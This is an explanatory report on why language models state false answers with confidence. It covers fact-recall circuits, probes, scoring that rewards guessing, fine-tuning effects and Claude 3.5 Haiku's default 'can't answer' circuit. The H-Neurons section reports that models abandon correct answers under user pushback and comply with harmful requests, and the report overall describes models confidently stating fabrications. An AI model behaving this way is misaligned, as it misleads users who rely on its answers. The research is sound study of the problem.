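# Why language models confabulate with confidence: refusal circuits, known-entity features and uncertainty inside the model

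## What confabulation is and how a language model reaches an answer

Confabulation is a fluent false answer that a language model states as fact. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time, and they can write false text as fluently as true text. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example. Asked for the function of the stard10 protein, Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat 70B answered that it holds back the mTOR pathway by inhibiting two complexes, mTORC1 and mTORC2. STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein, meaning it moves fats around, but the false answer has the grammar and vocabulary of a textbook entry. When the researchers sampled more answers to the same question, one gave the protein a role in the cell's skeleton, another in meiosis, and a third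 in breaking down fat in the liver.

When a model doesn't know the answer, saying "I don't know" is better than confabulating. Declining to answer for lack of knowledge is called abstention, and it differs from refusing a harmful request, although both may open with the same apology. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model answered 235 correctly, abstained on 147 and got 402 wrong. It graded its own answers, and two other AI systems checked the grades. All 147 abstentions were on questions about events after the model's training data ended. On obscure facts from before that date, which the training text probably contained, the model never abstained and was wrong about two times in three. A recent date in the question seems to have prompted abstention more than not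 knowing the answer did.

### A borrowed word

The term "confabulation" comes from medicine. StatPearls, a clinical reference work, defines it as a disorder in which a patient generates a false memory without intending to deceive, and notes that it is also called "honest lying". It distinguishes spontaneous confabulation from provoked confabulation, as when a patient asked to name the forty-fourth US president gives a wrong name instead of saying "I don't know". *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes a patient called Henry whose memory was impaired by frontal brain damage. Henry correctly said that he was married with four children, but then said he had been married for four months, when it had been thirty years. Asked how he could have four children after four months, he said they were adopted, which would make sense if he really had been married for only four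 months.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, extended the word to language models. They define it as the generation of narrative details that "while incorrect, are not recognized as such", reconstructed from existing knowledge, expectations and context. They object to the more common word, "hallucination", because it means a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also prefer "confabulation" for text, but keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition systems that insert words nobody spoke. They warn that the models resemble patients in behaviour but not in mechanism. The US standards agency NIST has also adopted "confabulation". According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and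 Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), NIST uses it for any false content that a system presents with confidence. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, define it quite differently, in terms of a tendency to tell a coherent story.

Confabulation differs from lying and from honest error. A lie requires a speaker who believes the statement is false and means to mislead. A model makes an honest error when it repeats a mistake that it learned as fact from its training text, such as a popular misconception. De Boer and colleagues call such a model misinformed and do not count its answer as confabulation.

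Farquhar and colleagues make the same distinctions and then narrow the term further. They define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, under identical instructions. This definition is useful because anyone can test for confabulation by asking again, and the team's detection method, semantic entropy, does roughly that. Later work such as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the same narrow definition.

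From here on, "confabulation" has the wider sense given in the opening sentence, and "hallucination" appears only where a source uses it. The narrow sense would exclude invented answers that don't vary. A model with no information about a person may give the same invented birthplace every time because one city is the most likely guess. The narrow sense is also hard to apply to the many experiments that record only the model's single most probable answer, since one answer doesn't show whether others would have differed. The drawback of the wider sense is that a consistent invention and a learned mistake look the same from outside the model.

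*Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a paper on the philosophy of memory, argues that a confabulation need not be false, because the same process can happen to produce a true statement. Similarly, a language model that blindly guesses a person's birthplace is occasionally right, and the experimenter then scores the answer as correct. Error counts therefore understate how often a model answers without grounds.

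Others would drop the medical vocabulary altogether. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the model to a pupil who fills in every box on a test because a blank earns nothing. Alexander first meant to call the answers lies, but decided against it because the model gives its real best guess and has no better answer to hide. He still holds that the model "knows" the guess is poor, and cites findings that features related to deception are active while a model makes something up. That is weak evidence of intent, since the same features could equally be active when a model writes fiction. The choice of word matters because "guess" suggests that something inside the model registers the weakness of the answer, whereas Smith and colleagues' definition assumes that nothing does. Which view is right is an empirical question,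 and answering it requires some knowledge of how the model works.

### From text to the next token

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model then gives a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in the older GPT-2 and about 152,000 in Qwen3-1.7B. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by probability, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

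Softmax probabilities always add up to one, so some token always ranks highest, however weak the grounds for it. There is no separate option for "no answer". For a model to abstain, tokens that begin an abstention, such as the "I" in "I don't know", must score higher than the tokens that begin an answer.

The work between input and logits happens in a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen3-1.7B. At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, or vector, which in that model has 2,048 entries. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it:

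*new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output*

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Layers add to it rather than overwrite it, so one component can push towards an answer while another pushes against it, and the final logits reflect the sum.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes how much the current position should draw from each earlier one and what to copy from it. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, detecting patterns in that position's vector and adding to the vector in response. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into the logits for the next token.

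Developers build an AI assistant in two stages, which the OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats separately. In pretraining, a model learns the distribution of language in a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that replies to users consistently. Base models already recall facts, but a settled habit of telling users when information is missing comes mostly from post-training.

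### How a model recalls a fact

The standard account of factual recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two base models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly. Each prompt names a subject and a relation, and the model supplies the attribute. For example, given "Beats Music is owned by", the model should continue with "Apple".

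1. **Enrichment.** The subject's last token is "Music". Attention brings in "Beats" from the position before it, so that the vector comes to stand for the company and not for music in general. The MLPs of the early layers then add many attributes that training has tied to that company, its owner among them.
2. **Transfer.** The last position in the prompt is "by". Information from the words "is owned by" gathers there first and makes the vector work like a query for an owner. In the middle and upper layers, attention heads at "by" then draw on the enriched vector at "Music".
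3. **Extraction.** Out of everything stored about the company, the attribute that fits the query comes through. The heads add it to the vector at "by", the logit for "Apple" rises above the rest, and the model outputs "Apple".

In the now common summary, given by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, early layers add information to the model's representation of the subject, middle-layer attention carries the result to the last position, and upper layers extract the attribute. Geva and colleagues give the attention heads a larger role. In their data, the heads mostly extract the attribute themselves as they carry it to the last position.

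The evidence for enrichment came from converting the subject's vector, partway through the network, into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top-ranked tokens included "NFL" and "quarterback". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were associated with the subject. Switching off a run of early MLPs in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

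To study the transfer, the researchers used attention knockout, which blocks one position from drawing on another over a range of layers. Cutting the last position off from the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the relation words lowered it by 35–45%, and did so at earlier layers, which indicated that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. For extraction, they found that in 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the output of some attention layer already had the final answer as its top token. That token ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads were selecting the answer rather than just passing the vector along.

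Later work supports this outline but complicates the details. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early MLPs were dominant in GPT and Llama models, but that early attention mattered more in Qwen-based models. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied enrichment in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They ran the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and, at chosen layers, replaced the activity at Merkel's name with activity from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the answer did not depend on those layers. Most facts required several layers, often not adjacent ones, and most had at least one backup route through other layers. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual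 Recall* (2026) reports that when the right answer depends on a date, the date can act through two parallel routes, either by reshaping the subject's vector or by acting on the last position directly. The three steps are therefore safer to treat as a rough division of labour than as processes with fixed locations in the model.

A more serious limit for this report is that Geva and colleagues examined only correct answers. When the subject is a person the model learned almost nothing about, enrichment adds little, but the relation words still produce a query, the upper layers still run, and softmax still gives some token the highest probability. If the query is for a city, the most likely output is a city's name. Nothing in the three steps would prevent this, so any tendency to abstain must come from elsewhere in the model.

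How often language models fail to recall information is fairly predictable. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to models' recall of scholarly references, based on the model's size and how often the topic appears in training data. The curve accounted for about 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models. At the low end of the curve, which the paper calls "a floor of templated fabrication", models produce text in the form of a reference but invent the content.

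### Looking inside: features, probes and interventions

People can't read the vectors in the residual stream directly, so researchers look in them for features, which are directions that each tend to represent one recognisable concept. In an idealised example from *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), a Michael Jordan feature becomes active at the token "Jordan", and the MLP weights leading out of it add facts about him. In practice, models represent far more features than they have neurons (the individual units of an MLP), so a single neuron rarely has a single meaning.

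A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network designed to undo this packing. It learns to rebuild each vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, with a penalty that keeps all but a few of the weights at zero. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly. Researchers name each direction after reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so the names are human judgements.

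An attribution graph uses features to explain one output token. Its nodes are the features active on a single prompt, and its links show how much each feature raised or lowered later features and, finally, the token's logit. The graph describes only that prompt. It is built from an approximate copy of the model, and its links remain hypotheses until someone tests them in the model itself.

A probe is a simpler tool. To build one, a researcher records the model's internal vectors for many questions, labels each by outcome, such as whether the answer was right or wrong, and trains a basic classifier to predict the label from the vector. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing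 and 1.0 is perfect separation. Farquhar and colleagues' detection method, which uses sampled answers and no probe, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, which means it ranks about four in five such pairs correctly.

A probe's high score can overstate how much it reads from the model. Kazei's probe on Qwen3-1.7B distinguished upcoming abstentions from upcoming wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944, but most of the information it appeared to read from the model was also in the question. A classifier that uses only the question, including its dates, topic and expected difficulty, also does well, and the probe's accuracy was only 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the best such baseline. When the task was to predict whether the answer would be correct, the margin shrank to about three points or less, which is within the noise.

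Even a probe that passes this control shows only a correlation. The information is present in the vector, but later layers may not use it. Testing for a cause requires changing the activity and observing the output. Attention knockout removes some of the activity, activation patching (the exchange of Gates for Merkel) replaces some of it, and steering adds or subtracts a chosen direction. By pushing Qwen3-1.7B's internal state along an abstention direction, Kazei could make the first token open an abstention every time, but only about a third of the replies went on to be abstentions. The rest went back to supplying an answer. The direction has a causal effect, but it affects the opening words far more than the whole reply.

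Interventions can also mislead. A strong push can put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces, and a knockout can look harmless because a backup route takes over. Different interventions can also give conflicting results. In the Qwen-based models, Choe and colleagues found that restoring early attention activity in a damaged run did much to bring back the right answer, which suggests that those layers matter. Yet severing the same layers by the usual method changed almost nothing, and the expected loss appeared only when the team set the layers' output to zero.

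## How training teaches models to guess

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and later training mostly rewards it for right answers, so "I don't know" is seldom the best output under either. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) gives a detailed account of how this produces confabulation. The paper, a revision of the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, presents a mathematical proof about pretraining and, separately, a claim about how developers score models afterwards.

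The preprint opens with an example about the birthday of its first author, Adam Kalai. The researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

Training text contains falsehoods, and a model can repeat them. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will generate errors even if every training text is true. Their proof compares generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid.

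The judging task is a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and to reject it otherwise. The theorem is:

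*generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ*

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. When the theorem is applied to questions, the counts are made separately for each one. A question about a birthday has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005.

The factor of two comes from the test's two kinds of mistake. If the rule accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The test presents it with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the model generates the error at least twice as often as the test presents it. If the rule rejects a true statement, the model has given it too little probability. A calibrated model produces low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training source. True statements can contribute only a small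 probability to that output, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

In this proof, calibration is measured only by δ, the gap between the share of training texts to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off and the share of its own output above the same cut-off. A small δ does not require that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if the two shares differed, scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down would reduce the training loss.

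The theorem implies that models will generate errors wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows learnable patterns. Counting letters is harder for some models because they receive text as tokens, which can contain several letters. DeepSeek-V3 receives DEEPSEEK as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3" when researchers asked how many Ds the word contains. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no model, however good, can work out one person's birthday from other people's.

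For arbitrary facts like these, the proof gives a bound based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. This builds on an estimator due to Alan Turing: the share of items that occur once in a sample predicts the chance that the next item will be entirely new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and people will ask about those too. With at least 99% probability over the choice of facts and training examples,

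*error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ*

where *N* is the number of training examples. Suppose that 20% of birthday examples are singletons and that there are 100 million examples. The second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, which leaves an error rate of at least 18%, less any miscalibration. With only a million examples the third term grows to almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. The paper's rule of thumb, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% errors, is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. It is a good one there, because the paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate stays close to 20%. The method memorises every fact it has seen and guesses evenly among the possible answers to the rest, apart from a share of abstentions that matches the training data.

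The bound doesn't explain every confabulation. Authors publicise their books and articles, so references to them tend to appear many times in training text, yet language models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that models represent such facts poorly. That fits the evidence from *Predictable Confabulations* that how well a model recalls references depends on its size as well as on how often the topic appears.

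The theorem allows for models that never confabulate, though several other papers have argued that confabulation is inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, which the theorem permits because the system's δ is large. A base model can't easily do the same, because pretraining penalises it for departing so far from the distribution of ordinary text. Post-training doesn't have this constraint, so there must be another reason why finished assistants still confabulate.

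### Why scoring rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers test their models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* on average, which is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero.

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is then

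*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)*

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) A model with a confidence of 0.3 can expect 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 from answering, so it does better to abstain. The table gives the expected score for answering at several thresholds. Abstaining always scores 0.

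| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Confidence 0.3 | Confidence 0.6 | Confidence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The researchers examined how ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards treat abstention. Nine give it no credit, among them the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the software-repair test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user earns 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations earns 5 or 6. Ten benchmarks from mid-2025 are a small sample, and in some, such as SWE-bench, an attempt that fails a test does little harm, but developers publish these scores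 and compete on them.

Two OpenAI models rank differently depending on whether errors are penalized. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8% of the time. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each error subtracted one point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 out of 100 and o4-mini −56.2. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. On balance, only about one in ten of its extra answers was right, so most of its earlier abstentions had avoided a wrong answer.

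Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty for errors in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested the idea, together with a safeguard, on four models released in 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 42%, although it also made fewer errors. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. If the penalty was zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

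The same experiment also points to a problem with the proposal, because stating the stakes made the models abstain more, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. The researchers list other limits: users rarely attach a confidence threshold to a question, some errors do far more harm than others, and grading answers only as right, wrong or abstaining leaves no room for a hedged answer such as "I would guess".

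A larger gap in the evidence is that the experiment changes the prompts given to finished models and doesn't compare models trained under different scoring rules. It shows that the usual scores favour guessing, but not how much confabulation they have caused. Developers can also choose what to reward in training regardless of what public benchmarks measure, and other researchers have tried rewarding calibration directly.

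OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucinations will not disappear as models improve, because some questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. The evidence so far supports this. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites large evaluations in which even leading models failed to abstain reliably, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixed the failure.

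### How later training changes the tendency

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and post-training usually includes it. Several researchers, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, suggested that it could accidentally teach models to confabulate. If the examples contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining, the model is trained to state things it has no basis for, and it might then do the same when answering other questions.

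In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's base model PaLM 2-S. They first sorted factual questions by whether the model could already answer them. They put each question in ten prompts with different worked examples, and collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples from each prompt. If none of these answers was right, they classed the fact as Unknown, as they did for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of Unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside those sets.

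The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. When the researchers stopped training early, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and their presence had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had dropped. A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

*accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × known share − 8.3 × unknown share*

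The shares are the fractions of the training set made up of learned known facts and learned Unknown facts. Predicted accuracy is 44.2% when the model has learned a set of only known facts, and 36.4% when half the set is Unknown. Accuracy also fell on facts that the model had previously recalled without fail. After training on Unknown facts alone, the model answered 95.6% of questions about those facts correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% at the end of training.

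These results could reflect a learned habit of guessing, but they could also have a simpler explanation, that new facts overwrite old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the two explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the effect in open Qwen and Llama models. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts, but it didn't fall when the training set contained no new facts.

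They then fine-tuned the model on invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb42". After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan, but even a million facts about random labels caused almost no forgetting. If the harm came from practice in stating baseless facts, both kinds of name should have caused it. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference between facts with similar internal representations.

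Their remedy supports this. When they penalised the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself, the loss of old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Updating only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model then learned almost none of the new ones.

This weakens the claim that unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning teach a model to guess, but neither study settles it, because both counted wrong answers to questions the model could once answer. These experiments would not detect whether a model had become more likely to guess about unfamiliar people if it kept everything it knew about Milan.

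Fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse instead of guessing. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a stage of post-training designed to make the model "know what it knows" rather than to add knowledge. The developers take a passage from the pretraining data and prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about it. They then sample several answers from the model and use Llama 3 to judge how informative they are. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, and the developers train the model to give that refusal instead of confabulating. They also add a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false claims are common.

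Kazei's comparison of models may show an effect of this stage. On two sets of trivia questions, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the best question-only baseline at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. That margin was 5.7 times Qwen3-1.7B's on one set and 2.2 times on the other. About 81% of the margin remained when Kazei trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on another. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no comparable stage, but the models differ in many other ways, so the stage is only a possible explanation. There is stronger evidence from Claude that fine-tuning creates mechanisms for abstaining, since it appears to have produced "can't answer" features that are active by default.

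### Neurons that predict false answers

If pretraining creates the tendency to answer, base models should already show some trace of it. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report such a trace. They looked for individual MLP neurons whose activity indicates that an answer is false, and named them H-Neurons, for "hallucination".

To find the H-Neurons, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of many general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without abstaining. GPT-4o marked the words in each reply that carried the factual claim, such as a person's name. For every neuron, the researchers measured the size of its output at those words as a fraction of its layer's total MLP output. They trained a classifier to recognise false answers from these fractions, with a penalty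 that forced most neurons' weights to zero. The H-Neurons are those left with a positive weight, and they make up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

On new TriviaQA questions, half of them answered falsely, this H-Neuron classifier was right 70–84% of the time across six models, compared with 56–68% for classifiers built from the same number of random neurons. It also predicted false answers to biomedical questions and answers about things that don't exist, such as the made-up medicine "volor pri octacap". It clearly failed only on invented things with Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 43%, worse than chance.

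To test whether the neurons play a causal role, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by factors from 0 to 3. Raising it generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (for example, by describing the feathers of cats), follow misleading text in the prompt, drop a right answer when the user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Lowering it generally had the opposite effect. The researchers infer that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety, and that confabulation is one result. But the trend was uneven, and in some models compliance fell at intermediate settings. None of the four tests measures how often a model invents an answer to an ordinary factual question. The researchers also say that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough for effective control.

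Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter Gemma models. In Gemma 3 4B, detection still worked well on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.81) and biomedical questions (0.97), but less well on a set of questions from web searches (0.63). Switching the neurons off had a small effect, lowering accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in one model and 0.9 in the other. Removing a cause of false answers would ideally raise accuracy, but the grading counted abstentions as incorrect, which could have hidden an improvement.

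The method's choice of neurons was also somewhat arbitrary. It selected 22 across three sets of questions in Gemma 3 4B. None appeared in all three selections, and the activity of 19 closely tracked that of neurons it did not select. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the method finds a few representatives of a larger group. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, question whether there is a single such group. They tested five models on six kinds of material, including law, finance and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 when training and testing used the same kind of material, but 0.563 when they used different kinds, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

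The evidence that H-Neurons arise in pretraining is stronger than the evidence that they cause confabulation. Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers they had trained on the six assistants, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. The AUROC was above chance for every model and every set of questions, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the two Mistral models. In most of the models, post-training also changed these neurons' weights less than those of a typical neuron. Some internal sign of a false answer therefore exists before the model is trained as an assistant, which fits the statistical argument about pretraining. But these neurons may not help cause the model to answer. The model's activity at the answer words may look different simply because it failed to recall the fact.

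## The default "can't answer" circuit in Claude and how name recognition switches it off

The most detailed account of how an assistant declines to answer is a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens inside the model when a user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented person.

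When Haiku was given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with nothing to indicate a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball" and explained that pickleball combines elements of tennis, badminton and table tennis. Pretraining favours a plausible guess here because a sentence that starts this way usually goes on to name a sport. Haiku was then asked for a one-word answer to which sport Batkin plays, this time in the format used for conversations with users, where labels mark the human's words and the assistant's reply. It apologised and said that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

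Both replies came from the same finished assistant, Haiku, with the conversation labels left out the first time, so the comparison shows that the format matters. The researchers describe the first case as Haiku operating as a base model and attribute the difference to fine-tuning, but showing directly what fine-tuning changed would require the same test on the model from before that stage.

### Why Haiku declines to name Batkin's sport

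To explain the apology, the researchers drew an attribution graph for its first token, "I", using the method described in *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. They build a "replacement model" in which a more readable component called a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the MLPs' output instead of its own input. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features. For each prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from Haiku and add "error nodes" to make up any difference between the replacement and the original. They then group features with related meanings and similar roles by hand, and label each group.

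In the Batkin graph, features related to sport raise the logits of the names of sports, while "can't answer" features raise the logit of "I", the usual first word of Haiku's apologies. The "can't answer" features are labeled that way because, in other texts, they become active when the assistant questions the premise of a question or says that it has too little information. In this prompt, the probability of "I" was 99.7%, and that of "Chess", the highest-ranked sport, was 0.01%.

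The "can't answer" features get their activity from two sources, one of which is a set of features that are active in conversations between a human and an assistant generally, whatever the human has asked. Lindsey and colleagues call declining the default because the conversation format alone pushes Haiku towards it, and something else has to cancel that push before Haiku can answer. They don't mean that Haiku declines most questions.

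The rest comes from "unknown name" features. The tokens of Batkin's name activate these, and so does a general feature for first names, so Haiku seems to treat any name as unfamiliar until other features indicate otherwise. The "unknown name" label is less certain than the "can't answer" label, because in ordinary text these features activate on last names of all kinds, and the researchers identified them as signs of an unknown name only from their role in this circuit.

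### How Michael Jordan's name changes the outcome

When the researchers asked the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball" with a probability of 99.9%. The "can't answer" features were inactive or much weaker than in the Batkin prompt. Features related to Jordan had activated what the researchers call "known answer" and "known entity" features, which become active when a user asks the assistant about people or things it probably knows about. The experiments treat these two kinds as one group, so this report calls them all known-entity features. Other researchers had found similar features in open models.

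Known-entity features lower the activity of the "can't answer" features. Features specific to Jordan also do this directly. The table gives the direction of each connection.

| Source | Target | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation format | "Can't answer" features | Raises |
| Any personal name | "Unknown name" features | Raises |
| "Unknown name" features | "Can't answer" features | Raises |
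| Michael Jordan features | Known-entity features | Raises |
| Michael Jordan features | "Can't answer" features | Lowers |
| Known-entity features | "Unknown name" features | Lowers |
| Known-entity features | "Can't answer" features | Lowers |
| "Can't answer" features | The token "I", opening an apology | Raises |

The conversation format itself activates the "can't answer" features, so an unfamiliar name isn't needed to switch them on. A familiar name switches them off, while an unfamiliar one such as Batkin's adds to their activity and, more importantly, does not suppress them.

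The answer itself comes from two routes other than the known-entity features, both of which raise the logit of "Basketball". One runs through features specific to Jordan, and the other is a general push to name some sport, triggered by the word "sport". Once the "can't answer" features are suppressed, Haiku outputs the answer these routes promote most strongly. Batkin has no specific features, only the general route, so suppressing the "can't answer" features in that prompt should make Haiku guess.

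### Changing the features by hand

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing the same features in Haiku itself. They set the activity of one group of features to a multiple of its normal level, using negative multiples to suppress it, and recorded the next-token probabilities.

| Question about | Group changed | Multiple | Resulting first tokens |
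|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | "I" 99.7%, "Chess" 0.01% |
| Batkin | Known-entity | +5 | "Chess" 51%, "Tennis" 14%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10 | "Chess" 39%, "Tennis" 11.5% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" | −20 | "Chess" 88%, "I" 1% |
| Jordan | None | – | "Basketball" 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" | +20 | "I" 54%, "Basketball" 34% |
| Jordan | Known-entity | −20 | 91% for a token leading to words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
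| Jordan | "Unknown name" | +20 | "Basketball" 99% |

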